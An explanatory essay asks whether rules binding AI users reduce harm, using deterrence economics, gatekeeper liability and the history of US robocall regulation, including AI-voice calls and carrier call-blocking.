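# Do rules that only law-abiding users obey reduce harm from AI?

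## What a use restriction is and how it could reduce harm

Many government and company rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to the people who use it. A legislature may make it a crime to publish a fake sexual image of a real person, and a chatbot company may forbid its customers to write scam messages with its product. State legislators in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

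A common objection to rules on users is that criminals ignore laws. A chatbot's terms of service will not stop someone willing to defraud a pensioner. People have made the same objection to bans on unwanted automated phone calls and to export controls on encryption software. Both sides of the American gun debate have worked the argument out with some care.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who supports gun rights, distinguishes whether it would be good for everyone to give up their guns from whether it would be good to have a law requiring it (*Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, 2016). On his view, the test of a proposed law is whether things improve "when those who are most likely to follow this law follow it" and the likely lawbreakers break it. Huemer thinks a gun ban fails this test because hunters and people who fear a violent ex-husband would mostly comply, while a man prepared to commit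 armed robbery would hardly be deterred by a misdemeanour charge. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly worry that an AI rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, "burdening compliant actors while bad actors ignore requirements".

The objection is that a rule on users changes the behaviour only of people who would obey it, that those people cause little of the harm, and that they bear most of the burden. This may be true of some harms and false of others, but it does not follow from the fact that criminals break laws. Two economists, Cook and Leitzel (1996), showed this for guns in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*. Their opponents reason that regulations bind only licensed gun shops and criminals buy elsewhere, so regulations cannot affect criminals' access to guns. Cook and Leitzel reject this conclusion because a rule on the legal market can still change supply in the illegal one. They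 also reject the premise that regulation reaches only licensed shops, since the authorities can disrupt the illegal market directly.

### Rules on users and rules on infrastructure

A use restriction is a rule that forbids certain uses of a technology, and the authorities enforce it mainly by punishing people after they break it. A speed limit is one example. Any driver can break it at any time, so it works only to the extent that drivers accept it or fear a fine.

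An infrastructure rule applies to those who make, host, carry, sell or finance a technology, and it can stop a use whether or not the user obeys. If a government requires truck makers to fit a device that holds the vehicle below a set speed, the driver's willingness to obey the speed limit matters much less. One statute can contain both use restrictions and infrastructure rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law, makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake (a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without consent) and requires online platforms to remove such images when notified.

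Terminology varies between authors. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use "usage restrictions" to mean measures, such as content filters, that make a use of an AI system difficult or impossible. A law requiring developers to fit those filters would be an infrastructure rule. So would a law requiring suppliers to verify customers' identities before giving them access, a check businesses often call know-your-customer.

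Technical barriers can fail too. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. This was possible because Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

### Who causes the harm

People who cause harm with a technology fall into three rough groups. Compliant people follow a rule once it exists. They do harm because they are careless or because what they do is still legal, such as a campaign consultant who puts out a fabricated video of an opponent in a state with no law against it. Deterrable people would break the rule if they expected to get away with it, such as a student who would make a fake nude of a classmate but fears expulsion. Determined offenders will break the rule unless someone physically or technically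 prevents them. A typical example is a fraud ring working from a country whose police do not cooperate with the victims' police.

The gun debate depends largely on the relative size of these groups. Supporters of gun control answer Huemer that ordinary citizens also kill, in the heat of an argument with a relative or neighbour. He replies that most killers already have criminal records. Data can in principle settle this disagreement about who causes the harm.

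Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. That definition suits their purpose, but judging user rules by misuse alone leaves out careless people, whom a plain rule influences most easily.

People also move between groups. Someone who looks like a determined offender while the police cannot trace him may be deterred once they can.

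### When the threat of punishment works

Deterrence means reducing an offence by making punishment likely or severe enough to outweigh the gain. Its standard economic account comes from Gary Becker, who began from the premise that "obedience to law is not taken for granted". Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a chapter first published as an article in 1968, assumed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In its simplest form:

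offend if G > p × F

G is the gain from the offence over the best lawful alternative, p is the chance of punishment, and F is the size of the punishment in money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud gains $1,000 over that alternative and the fine is $50,000. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, the expected fine is $500 and the fraud is profitable. Raising the chance to 3 per cent makes the expected fine $1,500, which is more than the gain.

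Becker's fuller version allows for attitudes to risk. An offender who gets Y from the crime has an expected utility of

p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pF, and tripling the fine deters exactly as well as tripling the chance of punishment. Catching people costs money, so with such offenders the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously.

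Real offenders seem to respond differently. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in which the probability of punishment usually affected the number of offences more than its size did. In the model, this implies that offenders on balance like risk.

In a later review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. A study in Florida found almost no sudden drop in offending at age 18, when young people become subject to the harsher adult courts. In Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 per cent relative to similar spots without the extra patrols. Being caught must still have unpleasant consequences. In another randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got many people to pay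 overdue fines. Nagin suggests that certainty matters more because arrest alone can damage a person's standing with family and friends, however light the sentence.

These findings come mostly from street crime and may not apply well to online fraud and abuse. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but Nagin notes that fraud was less affected. Police on the street probably never kept fraud down. An anonymous offender abroad also has little to fear from neighbours' disapproval.

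Cook and Leitzel give several reasons why raising the penalty does not make up for a low chance of capture. Many offenders could never pay a fine as large as the harm they do. Some are too young, drunk or ill to weigh consequences, and most people think it unjust to impose a huge penalty for a petty offence. Curl and Rozenshtein accordingly suggest that money spent on detection may do more than higher statutory penalties. Elsewhere in their guide, they recommend high statutory penalties for end users, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

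### Adding up the effect of a rule

The net effect of a rule depends on how much harm each group causes and how much of it the rule stops. It can be written as:

N = aC + bD + cO − M − L

C, D and O are the yearly harm that compliant actors, deterrable people and determined offenders would cause without the rule. The rule stops shares a, b and c of that harm, respectively. M is displacement, the harm that moves to another place, tool or time instead of ending. L is the legitimate-user cost, the expense, delay or lost use that the rule imposes on people who meant no harm.

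L tends to be large for dual-use tools, which serve both lawful and harmful purposes, such as a program that searches computers for security holes. L includes lost protection, which is Huemer's main objection to gun bans. Anderljung and Hazell use the term Misuse-Use Tradeoff for the same problem, that a restriction may reduce good uses more than bad ones.

The table applies one user rule to two harms, using invented numbers. Each harm totals 100 units a year. The rule stops 90 per cent of the harm from compliant actors, half of the harm from deterrable people and none from determined offenders. A fifth of the harm that deterrable people give up moves elsewhere. Lawful users lose 12 units in both cases.

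| Invented units per year | Most harm from compliant and deterrable people | Most harm from determined offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from compliant actors (C) | 50 | 5 |
| Harm from deterrable people (D) | 40 | 10 |
| Harm from determined offenders (O) | 10 | 85 |
| Harm avoided, compliant actors | 45 | 4.5 |
| Harm avoided, deterrable people | 20 | 5 |
| Harm avoided, determined offenders | 0 | 0 |
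| Displacement (M) | −4 | −1 |
| Legitimate-user cost (L) | −12 | −12 |
| **Net effect (N)** | **+49** | **−3.5** |

The same rule, with the same wording and enforcement, clearly succeeds in one column and narrowly fails in the other. In the failing case, harm still falls by 8.5 units, but lawful users lose 12. The expression also makes rules that need heavy policing look better than they are, because it leaves out the cost of police, courts and punishment, which Becker counts as part of the social loss.

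The right-hand column is also close to break-even. The rule would break even if it somehow stopped a little over 4 per cent of the determined offenders' harm, without displacement. It is therefore worth considering whether a rule on users can affect people who ignore it.

### How a user rule can reach people who ignore it

One way a use restriction could reduce harm is by giving other people legal grounds to act. A web host or payment firm has a weak case for cutting off a customer whose conduct is lawful, and a court has little reason to order a seizure. Once the conduct is illegal or breaks a contract, the companies and the court can act. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers could withdraw access from users who violate their terms, and could make a system's text traceable to its source when the police present a warrant.

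A rule can also produce evidence. Federal law in the United States requires gun dealers to check buyers' backgrounds and keep records. When dealers comply, their records help police trace guns used in crimes, even though the criminals themselves may have obeyed no rules. According to Vital City's *The Case Against Futility*, a 2025 article on gun policy, changes to federal law in 2022 also made it easier to prosecute people who buy guns for those barred from owning them. Prosecutors can bring such cases before anyone uses the gun in a shooting.

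The third way a use restriction could reduce harm is by changing norms. Curl and Rozenshtein say that punishing particular acts, such as making synthetic pornography of real people, signals which uses of AI violate shared norms and helps shape expectations. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and it would presumably influence careless or wavering people more than a committed fraudster.

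There is some evidence that weak rules matter even when many people break them. Missouri repealed its permit requirement for handgun buyers in 2007, and Vital City reports that gun violence rose as a result, partly because people barred from owning guns could get them from dealers more easily. This example supports infrastructure rules at least as much as user rules, since dealers did most of the enforcing by refusing to sell without a permit.

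### Choosing whom to regulate

Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper liability" for putting the burden on someone like the shopkeeper. It makes a party legally responsible for misconduct that it did not commit or mainly profit from but might have prevented. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should impose this liability, considering cases that range from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire illegal immigrants.

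Gatekeepers are appealing largely because they are easier to deter than offenders. A fraudster abroad may face almost no chance of punishment, but a bank or phone company has an address, assets and a reputation, so the threat of a fine is credible. Gatekeepers are most useful at a chokepoint, a service that many offenders depend on and few suppliers provide.

Many organisations could act as gatekeepers for AI. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to map about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work materially depends on, and they call the other organisation downstream. They argue that such a map can help show where along the chain regulators are most likely to succeed. Their map is densest around the large model developers, because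 they started their search there, and it misses private deals.

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the same chain into seven kinds of actor:

- chip designers and manufacturers
- cloud computing providers
- data suppliers
- model developers
- firms that build applications on the models
- platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, through which an output reaches the world
- end users

The tightest chokepoints are upstream, where a single company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. But a restriction on chips applies to a hospital's research and a scammer's mass mailing alike. Downstream firms and users know far more about what the AI is for, but there are far more of them to watch.

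One principle from tort law, the law of compensation for harm, is to place the burden on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein say that for deliberate misuse this may be the user, who chooses to do the harm. They also think that user rules work poorly when offenders are hard to identify or influence, and that chokepoints then become more valuable. The principle therefore helps little with determined offenders, such as a fraudster who could avoid the harm at no cost but won't. In those cases, the question is who could stop the harm at the lowest cost without the offender's cooperation.

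Another difficulty is that users understand their own purposes best but may not know a model's weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no actor in the chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act places its most specific and demanding duties to prevent misuse on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful models. Firms closer to the actual use have mostly general duties.

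Gatekeepers can also be bypassed. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only established firms may push activity towards less scrupulous ones. This shift corresponds to a large M in the expression above.

### What counts as evidence

Knowing whether a rule reduced harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If fraud falls after a new law, it may have been falling already, and if it rises, it might have risen faster without the law. Nagin describes how early studies of deterrence went wrong by comparing crime and punishment across American states. Punishment may affect crime, but crime also affects punishment, and those studies could not separate the two effects.

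Better studies use a comparison group or a sudden change unrelated to crime. When prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking longer federal sentences for gun crimes, researchers compared the city's gun homicides with those in cities that had followed similar trends beforehand. They also compared adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

A fall in offences may only mean that offenders have moved elsewhere, so displacement needs a separate check. Nagin reports on a review of nine evaluations of concentrated policing at high-crime spots. Seven found significant falls in crime, and the review found no material shift to the surrounding streets, where crime sometimes fell too. Researchers could look for a shift because they knew which streets were nearby. Online, offenders may move to another app, another country or a new phone number, so offences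 through one channel can fall while victims lose as much as before. Total losses or numbers of victims are a safer measure, where those data exist.

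## Consent and Do Not Call rules for people who place automated calls

The United States has restricted automated phone calls since 1991. Lawful businesses and fraudsters have been subject to the same rules, which allows a comparison of how they responded. Two federal agencies enforce the rules: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

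### What the law requires of callers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers calls made with an autodialer, which stores or generates phone numbers and dials them, and calls that play an artificial or prerecorded voice. Both are now known as robocalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) sets out the consent rules. A caller needs the recipient's prior consent for either kind of call to a mobile phone, except in an emergency, and needs it in writing if the call advertises something. The rules for home landlines are looser. A recorded advertisement still requires written consent, but a recorded message that sells nothing generally does not. The FCC treats automated texts as calls, so the consent rule for mobile phones applies to them too.

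Since 2003, people have been able to add their numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry, and telemarketers must stop calling a number within 31 days of its registration. The ban covers live salespeople as well as recordings. A company may still call its existing customers and anyone who has agreed in writing. The FTC counted more than 258 million registered numbers at the end of September 2025.

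Both measures are use restrictions. The phone network will connect a recorded sales call whether or not the recipient agreed to it, and the two agencies, state attorneys general or recipients who sue for compensation enforce the rules afterward. Separate, mostly newer rules require phone companies to authenticate callers and block suspicious traffic.

It is hard to know how many sales calls the two measures prevented, because nobody counts the calls that law-abiding firms decide not to make. A few indirect signs suggest that lawful telemarketers mostly comply. They pay fees for access to the registry, which a firm that meant to ignore the list would have little reason to do. The FTC also reports that most complaints in fiscal year 2025 concerned robocalls rather than live sales calls. This may be because companies with human sales staff respect the list and the people behind recorded scams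 do not, but it could also be because recordings annoy people more. The agency claims only that the registry lets people opt out of ["most legal telemarketing"](#) calls.

### Cheap internet calling and the complaint figures

Internet calling let people make robocalls without being in the United States or renting many phone lines, and let them display a false number on the recipient's screen. Senator John Thune said in 2018 that the new technology had made it "easier and cheaper for bad actors to make illegal robocalls". Callers often fake a local number so that the call seems to come from a neighbour. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 90 per cent of all robocalls, legal and illegal, appear to start within the United States. But a large share of illegal robocalls, and perhaps most, come from overseas, where American authorities have little power to enforce the law.

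Americans received nearly 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, according to comments that the National Consumer Law Center filed with the FCC (NCLC, 2025). In April 2026 they received 4.2 billion, or about 13 per person. These totals are a poor measure of harm because they include many calls that people want, such as reminders that a prescription is ready.

Complaints are a more direct measure of harm, and they fell for several years before rising again. The FTC received about five million reports of unwanted calls in fiscal year 2021 and about 48 per cent fewer in fiscal year 2025. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) notes that robocall complaints were also well below their 2017 peak. But CompliancePoint's *The FTC 2025 Do Not Call Registry Data Book Summarized* puts robocall complaints at roughly 133,000 a month in 2025, up almost 45 per cent in a year.

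The consent rule cannot easily explain the long fall in complaints, which began around 2021, when the rule had already been in force for three decades. The figures are also uncertain. The FTC warns in *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* that they come from unverified complaints, not a survey. People who have complained before without result may also stop complaining.

Scammers may also have switched to text messages. Automated texts averaged 7.3 billion a month in 2021 and reached 19.2 billion in December 2023. Reported losses to scammers who impersonated banks, government offices or others exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, and these scammers most often made contact by automated text.

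### Fines imposed and fines collected

The FCC can fine an illegal robocaller, but it cannot go to court to collect the money. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the caller or decides that other cases matter more. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases, and the department actively pursued two. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

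Two large penalties from 2024 do not establish that the government collected the money. In one case, a federal court ordered an Idaho man to pay $9.9 million for thousands of calls with falsified caller ID. The Congressional Research Service describes the money as recovered, but the Justice Department announcement it cites records only that the court imposed the penalty. In the other, a phone company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls settled for $10 million, but the government suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

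Penalties work better against companies that want to stay in business. Citizens Disability, which phoned people about disability benefits, agreed to pay $1 million to settle FTC allegations that it had made tens of millions of illegal calls, which works out to at most about 5 cents a call.

Becker's condition for offending, G > p × F, is that the gain exceeds the chance of punishment times the penalty, and it shows how these offenders differ. Suppose that a US firm and an untraceable caller abroad each make one million unlawful calls, earn a profit of 2 cents per call, and have $2 million that a government could in principle seize. The chance of collecting from the US firm is 2 in 9, the share of referred cases that the Justice Department pursued, which generously assumes that it collects in full whenever it pursues a case. The other figures are invented.

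| One million unlawful calls | US firm | Untraceable caller abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the calls | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance that the FCC identifies and fines the caller | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the government then collects | 2 in 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most that it could collect | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected penalty** | **about $44,000** | **$20** |

The firm would do better to obey, but not by much. If it cleared 5 cents a call instead of 2, it would make $50,000 on a million calls, and government fines alone would not deter it. The size of the fine matters too. At the rate Citizens Disability paid, a million calls would cost about $50,000 in fines, so the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 40 per cent to make a $20,000 gain unprofitable.

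For the caller abroad, the penalty would have to reach $2 billion before the calls stopped being profitable. American law may well permit a fine of that size. The 2019 TRACED Act, a robocall bill, allowed up to $10,000 for each intentional violation in the version the Senate passed, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal bulletins. At that rate, the maximum fine for a million calls would be $10 billion. But no such caller has $2 billion, and nobody knows where to find the caller. The QUIET Act, now before Congress, would double the maximum penalties for certain violations in which a caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Even if the amount collected doubled, the caller's expected penalty in this example would rise from $20 to $40.

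Changing who collects fines might help more. A bill in the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue for unpaid fines itself if the Justice Department did not act within a set time. That would make offenders inside the country more likely to pay, but it would do little about callers whom neither agency can find.

Private lawsuits widen the gap further. Recipients can sue without waiting for the government to act, so a known company faces many possible plaintiffs as well as two agencies, while an anonymous caller abroad faces almost none.

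### AI voices and the New Hampshire call

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, the Democratic operative(#) behind the calls, later said he had meant them as a warning about the dangers of AI.

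The FCC responded within weeks, voting unanimously in February 2024 to confirm that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Act. The law firm Lerman Senter explains that the ruling took effect immediately and that callers using such voices need the level of consent that existing rules require. They must also identify themselves at the start of the message and give a contact number. Although Congress wrote the Act long before anyone could clone a voice from a few online clips, the FCC needed no new statute to apply it to these calls.

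Kramer was acquitted of criminal voter suppression charges but still faced fines and civil damages under federal law, according to the Associated Press story *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, settled with the FCC in August 2024. It agreed to pay a $1 million civil penalty, strictly follow caller authentication rules, and check the information its customers gave it more thoroughly.

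Kramer was a well-known American political professional, the sort of person a use restriction ought to deter. The threat of punishment may have failed because his stated motive was to draw attention to a danger. Someone with that motive loses less from being caught than a fraudster does, and may even need to be caught.

In an earlier case with a more conventional motive, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls in 2020 falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, the two conservative hoaxers responsible, faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million under the 1991 Act.

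Violations of a consent rule are simple to prove. A prosecutor who alleges voter suppression has to show something about the caller's intent or the message's likely effect on voters. Under the 1991 Act, it can be enough to show that someone used an artificial voice to call a mobile phone without the owner's consent. This is useful against political hoaxers, who tend to live in the United States and to be traceable.

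The AI-voice ruling probably matters much less for fraud. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money is already committing a crime far more serious than calling without consent. It is also unclear whether the robocall rules cover such a call. The Congressional Research Service says it would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer, but the FCC's broader definition includes any call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice, however the caller dialled.

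The FCC also proposed in 2024 that callers disclose their use of AI. AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the idea, saying disclosure would alert people to possible fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. But a scammer who uses AI to imitate someone's grandson will not disclose it. If all honest callers did, some people might come to trust calls without a disclosure more.

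The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) told the FCC that the proposal was overly broad and would impose significant financial burdens on campaigns. The proposed definition was wide, covering any technology that used machine learning, including "predictive algorithms", to produce voice or text for an outgoing call. Consumer groups also wanted a narrower approach, though they favoured disclosure. In comments published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), they pointed out that many AI-voiced calls only remind someone of a medical appointment. They wanted special consent rules for riskier calls, such as those that clone a particular person's voice or hold a conversation.

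### What lawful callers pay

Class actions are probably the cost that American companies fear most. Some of these suits dispute whether consent that a customer gave is still valid. The FCC tightened its requirements for written consent in 2012, and companies were unsure whether earlier agreements still counted. JD Supra describes two firms that asked the FCC for relief while fighting class actions over telemarketing calls to former customers. The FCC accepted that the change had caused confusion and gave them more time to obtain new consent. A firm running scam calls from abroad doesn't have this problem because it never collects consent.

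Phone numbers also get reassigned, so a pharmacy may have a patient's consent to call a number that now belongs to a stranger. Since November 2021, callers have been able to check an FCC database of reassigned numbers. If the database wrongly shows that a number has not been reassigned, callers who relied on it are protected from liability. Lawful callers are the ones who use this database and pay to check it.

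The rules on withdrawing consent became so broad that consumer advocates joined the banks in asking for changes. Under a rule the FCC adopted in 2024, a person who replied "stop" to one kind of automated message would have withdrawn consent to every kind from that company. Someone tired of payment reminders could have unknowingly stopped fraud alerts too. The FCC repeatedly postponed this part of the rule, most recently to January 2027. In September 2026 it circulated a draft replacement, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), which would let a company apply "stop" only to the category of informational message the person replied to. No commenter had opposed changing the rule, although some wanted companies to offer a way to stop everything at once.

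The same draft would also relax a condition on fraud warnings from banks. Banks may send these warnings to mobile phones without prior consent, but only to a number that the customer personally gave them. The exemption does not cover a number the bank got from a spouse, or from caller ID when the customer rang. The condition therefore makes it harder for banks to warn people about fraud, even though the rule is meant to protect them from fraudsters. Burdens like these belong in L, the legitimate-user cost, although regulators can reduce them by redrafting, without giving up the consent rule.

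Courts have also limited the FCC's authority. Lead generators, such as comparison websites, collect visitors' details and sell them to companies looking for customers. One consent form could cover calls from a large group of sellers. From 27 January 2025, the FCC's one-to-one consent rule would have required separate written consent for each seller. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down three days before it was due to take effect, ruling that the agency had exceeded its powers. The FCC formally repealed it in July 2025.

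With this rule gone, callers can obey the law and still do harm. Someone who fills in a form for one insurance quote and then hears from a dozen companies may have consented on paper but still finds the calls a nuisance. Rules on users can reduce that kind of harm, because the companies involved follow the law and change their practices when it changes. Small sellers, who buy leads because they cannot afford to find customers themselves, would have borne part of the rule's cost.

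### The request to allow AI political calls

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to waive the consent requirement for political calls (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). The waiver would let callers use a recorded or artificial voice, including an AI voice, to make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. It would apply to all political callers, not just the Club for Growth.

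The Club for Growth proposed the conditions that already govern noncommercial recorded calls to landlines. Callers could ring the same number no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep their own do-not-call lists. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a summary of the case, reports that the landline exemption dates from a 1992 FCC order. Part of the group's argument is that the rules are inconsistent, since a campaign may play a recorded message to a voter's landline without consent but not to her mobile. It also notes that the FCC already allows certain automated calls about package deliveries and bank accounts without consent, and argues that political speech deserves at least as much protection. It says AI callers could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

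Opponents think the safeguards would do little. The three-call limit applies to each caller separately, as Rouzer (2026) points out in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center. If 40 campaigns, parties and advocacy groups each called one voter three times, that voter would get 120 calls in 30 days, or four a day. A caller would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, which is a long time at the end of a campaign. EPIC argued that unwanted political calls to mobile phones interrupt people just as much as other unwanted calls.

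The other objection is that the calls could deceive voters. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Swenson that an AI system talking with voters could make false promises about a candidate. Other state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Kramer's acquittal gives his argument some support, because if the consent rule no longer covered political calls, the authorities would have to rely more on laws that require proof of deception or intimidation.

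The FCC took public comments until 19 October, 15 days before the 3 November midterm elections. The petition was still pending on 20 October, and EPIC urged the commission to reject it as late as 30 October.

Whatever the FCC decides, the petition is evidence about who obeys the consent rule. The Club for Growth says that it and its affiliated political committees want to use AI calling tools to reach voters, and that the current rules "chill important political speech". So the rule was holding back calls that lawful groups wanted to make, while a group that intended to break it would have no reason to ask for an exemption. Critics can fairly count this as a burden on legitimate users. Some voters would have welcomed a call in their own language, and campaigns have no easy way to find out which ones before they dial.

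Others will say this shows the rule working as intended. The 1991 Act treats the unsolicited call itself as a harm, and lawful organisations can cause much of that harm. NCLC's comments quote a 2020 Supreme Court opinion, from a case involving the same association of political consultants, that describes Americans as "largely united in their disdain for robocalls". Callers who comply may therefore cause much of the nuisance but very little of the fraud.

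The petition does not show how many calls the rule prevents. Some of the AI calls would have replaced the texts, door visits and live calls that political groups already make. The landline exemption offers a possible test, because the same groups have been free to make recorded calls to landlines for more than 30 years. Comparing the number of political robocalls per landline and per mobile phone in the weeks before an election would give a rough estimate of how many calls the consent rule prevents, although landline users are older and campaigns may target them for that reason.

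## Rules for the phone companies that carry automated calls

Roy Cox and Aaron Jones were both under lifetime bans on telemarketing, after lawsuits by the FTC and the state of Texas, when they helped run the largest illegal robocall operation the FCC had ever investigated. The group made more than five billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers in three months of 2021, falsely claiming to sell car warranties, according to the FCC (2023). It displayed over a million different caller ID numbers, played recordings without consent, called numbers on the Do Not Call Registry and hid who was calling.

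A lifetime ban is about as strong as a use restriction gets short of prison, and the authorities knew exactly whom this ban bound. In July 2022 the FCC turned to the phone companies, first permitting them to cut off the group's traffic and then ordering every US carrier to block it. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, Rosenworcel called the order a first for the agency and said auto-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99 per cent.

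In August 2023, about a year after most of the calls had stopped, the FCC fined the group $299,997,000. The companies involved, some of them based in Hungary and Panama, had not responded when the FCC proposed the fine. The Justice Department seldom collects such fines, so this one probably did little to stop the calls.

Two call-blocking companies reported different falls in warranty calls. The 99 per cent figure comes from Robokiller, and Rosenworcel cited it when the FCC proposed the fine, some months after the blocking order. Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam Robocalls* reports that YouMail, a competitor, found an 80 per cent drop soon after Ohio's attorney general sued Cox, Jones and others. YouMail estimates national totals from calls to its own users, a different group from Robokiller's customers. Its chief executive, Alex Quilici, said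 that calls from the Cox and Jones group were near zero while other groups kept making warranty calls. That would fit an early fall of 80 per cent, with calls from the smaller groups declining later.

The lawsuit makes it harder to say what worked. Ohio sued under the 1991 Act, the same law that binds callers, and coordinated its suit with the FCC's action. The two men had already ignored lifetime bans, so another lawsuit probably did not scare them into stopping within weeks. But the 22 defendants included internet-calling companies that had let the calls through, which may have had more to lose than the two men.

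Later in 2022, the FCC used the same tool against student-loan scam calls, ordering carriers to block a company that it held responsible for up to 40 per cent of them. The FCC (2024) reports that these calls fell by 88 per cent from one month to the next. Blocking that company should have cut them by 40 per cent at most. Either the company's share was larger than the FCC thought, or other callers stopped at about the same time for their own reasons. A comparison of two months can't show which explanation is right.

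### How caller authentication works

Carriers can block a group's calls only if they can recognise them, which is hard when the group displays a million false numbers. The TRACED Act, passed in 2019, led the FCC to require a technical system called STIR/SHAKEN, which lets phone companies vouch for the number a call displays. Large carriers had to use it by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes the process:

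1. The caller's phone company creates a small data token when it puts the call onto an internet-based network. The token contains the calling number, the company's name and a grade of A, B or C. The company signs it with a digital key.
2. The token travels with the call through any carriers in between.
3. The recipient's phone company uses a matching public key to check the signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the number on the way.
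4. The recipient's phone company then uses the grade, along with other evidence, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The grade is called an attestation. An A means the caller's phone company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A C means it vouches for neither, as with many calls from abroad.

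A company needs a digital certificate to sign calls. An industry body sets the conditions for getting one and can have it revoked. Certificates also expire, so each company must periodically show that it still has permission to take part.

The system has limits even with full compliance. A signature shows where a call came from, not its purpose, so it cannot show whether the call is a scam or uses an AI voice. Signatures work only on internet-based networks, and many calls still pass through older equipment. The system does not cover text messages, because the FCC decided that the technology for authenticating them was not ready.

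When illegal calls get through, the industry can trace them. Each carrier on a call's route knows which company handed it the call, but may know nothing about the companies before that. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, starts with the recipient's phone company and asks each company in turn who passed it the call, until it reaches the caller's own provider or a dead end. The provider must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls. A signed token can help because it identifies the company that signed the call.

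Tracebacks also help regulators decide which companies to warn. In November 2023 the FCC and FTC wrote to seven gateway providers, the American companies that receive calls directly from foreign carriers. Tracebacks pointing to those seven then trended downward. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the warnings worked, because tracebacks depend on which calls people report and which ones investigators choose to trace. The foreign callers could also have switched to other gateways, which the FCC's figures don't cover.

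### The database and the duty to know who is calling

Since 2021 phone companies have had to register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, certifying whether they authenticate calls and describing what else they do to stop illegal ones. Other carriers may accept calls only from listed companies. Removing a company from the database therefore cuts it off from the rest of the US phone network, which is a much more reliable penalty than an uncollected fine.

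A phone company that serves callers directly must also know its customers and take effective measures to stop them from making illegal calls. A company that takes calls from another carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the carrier is not sending it a high volume of illegal traffic. Until now the FCC has let companies decide how to meet these duties.

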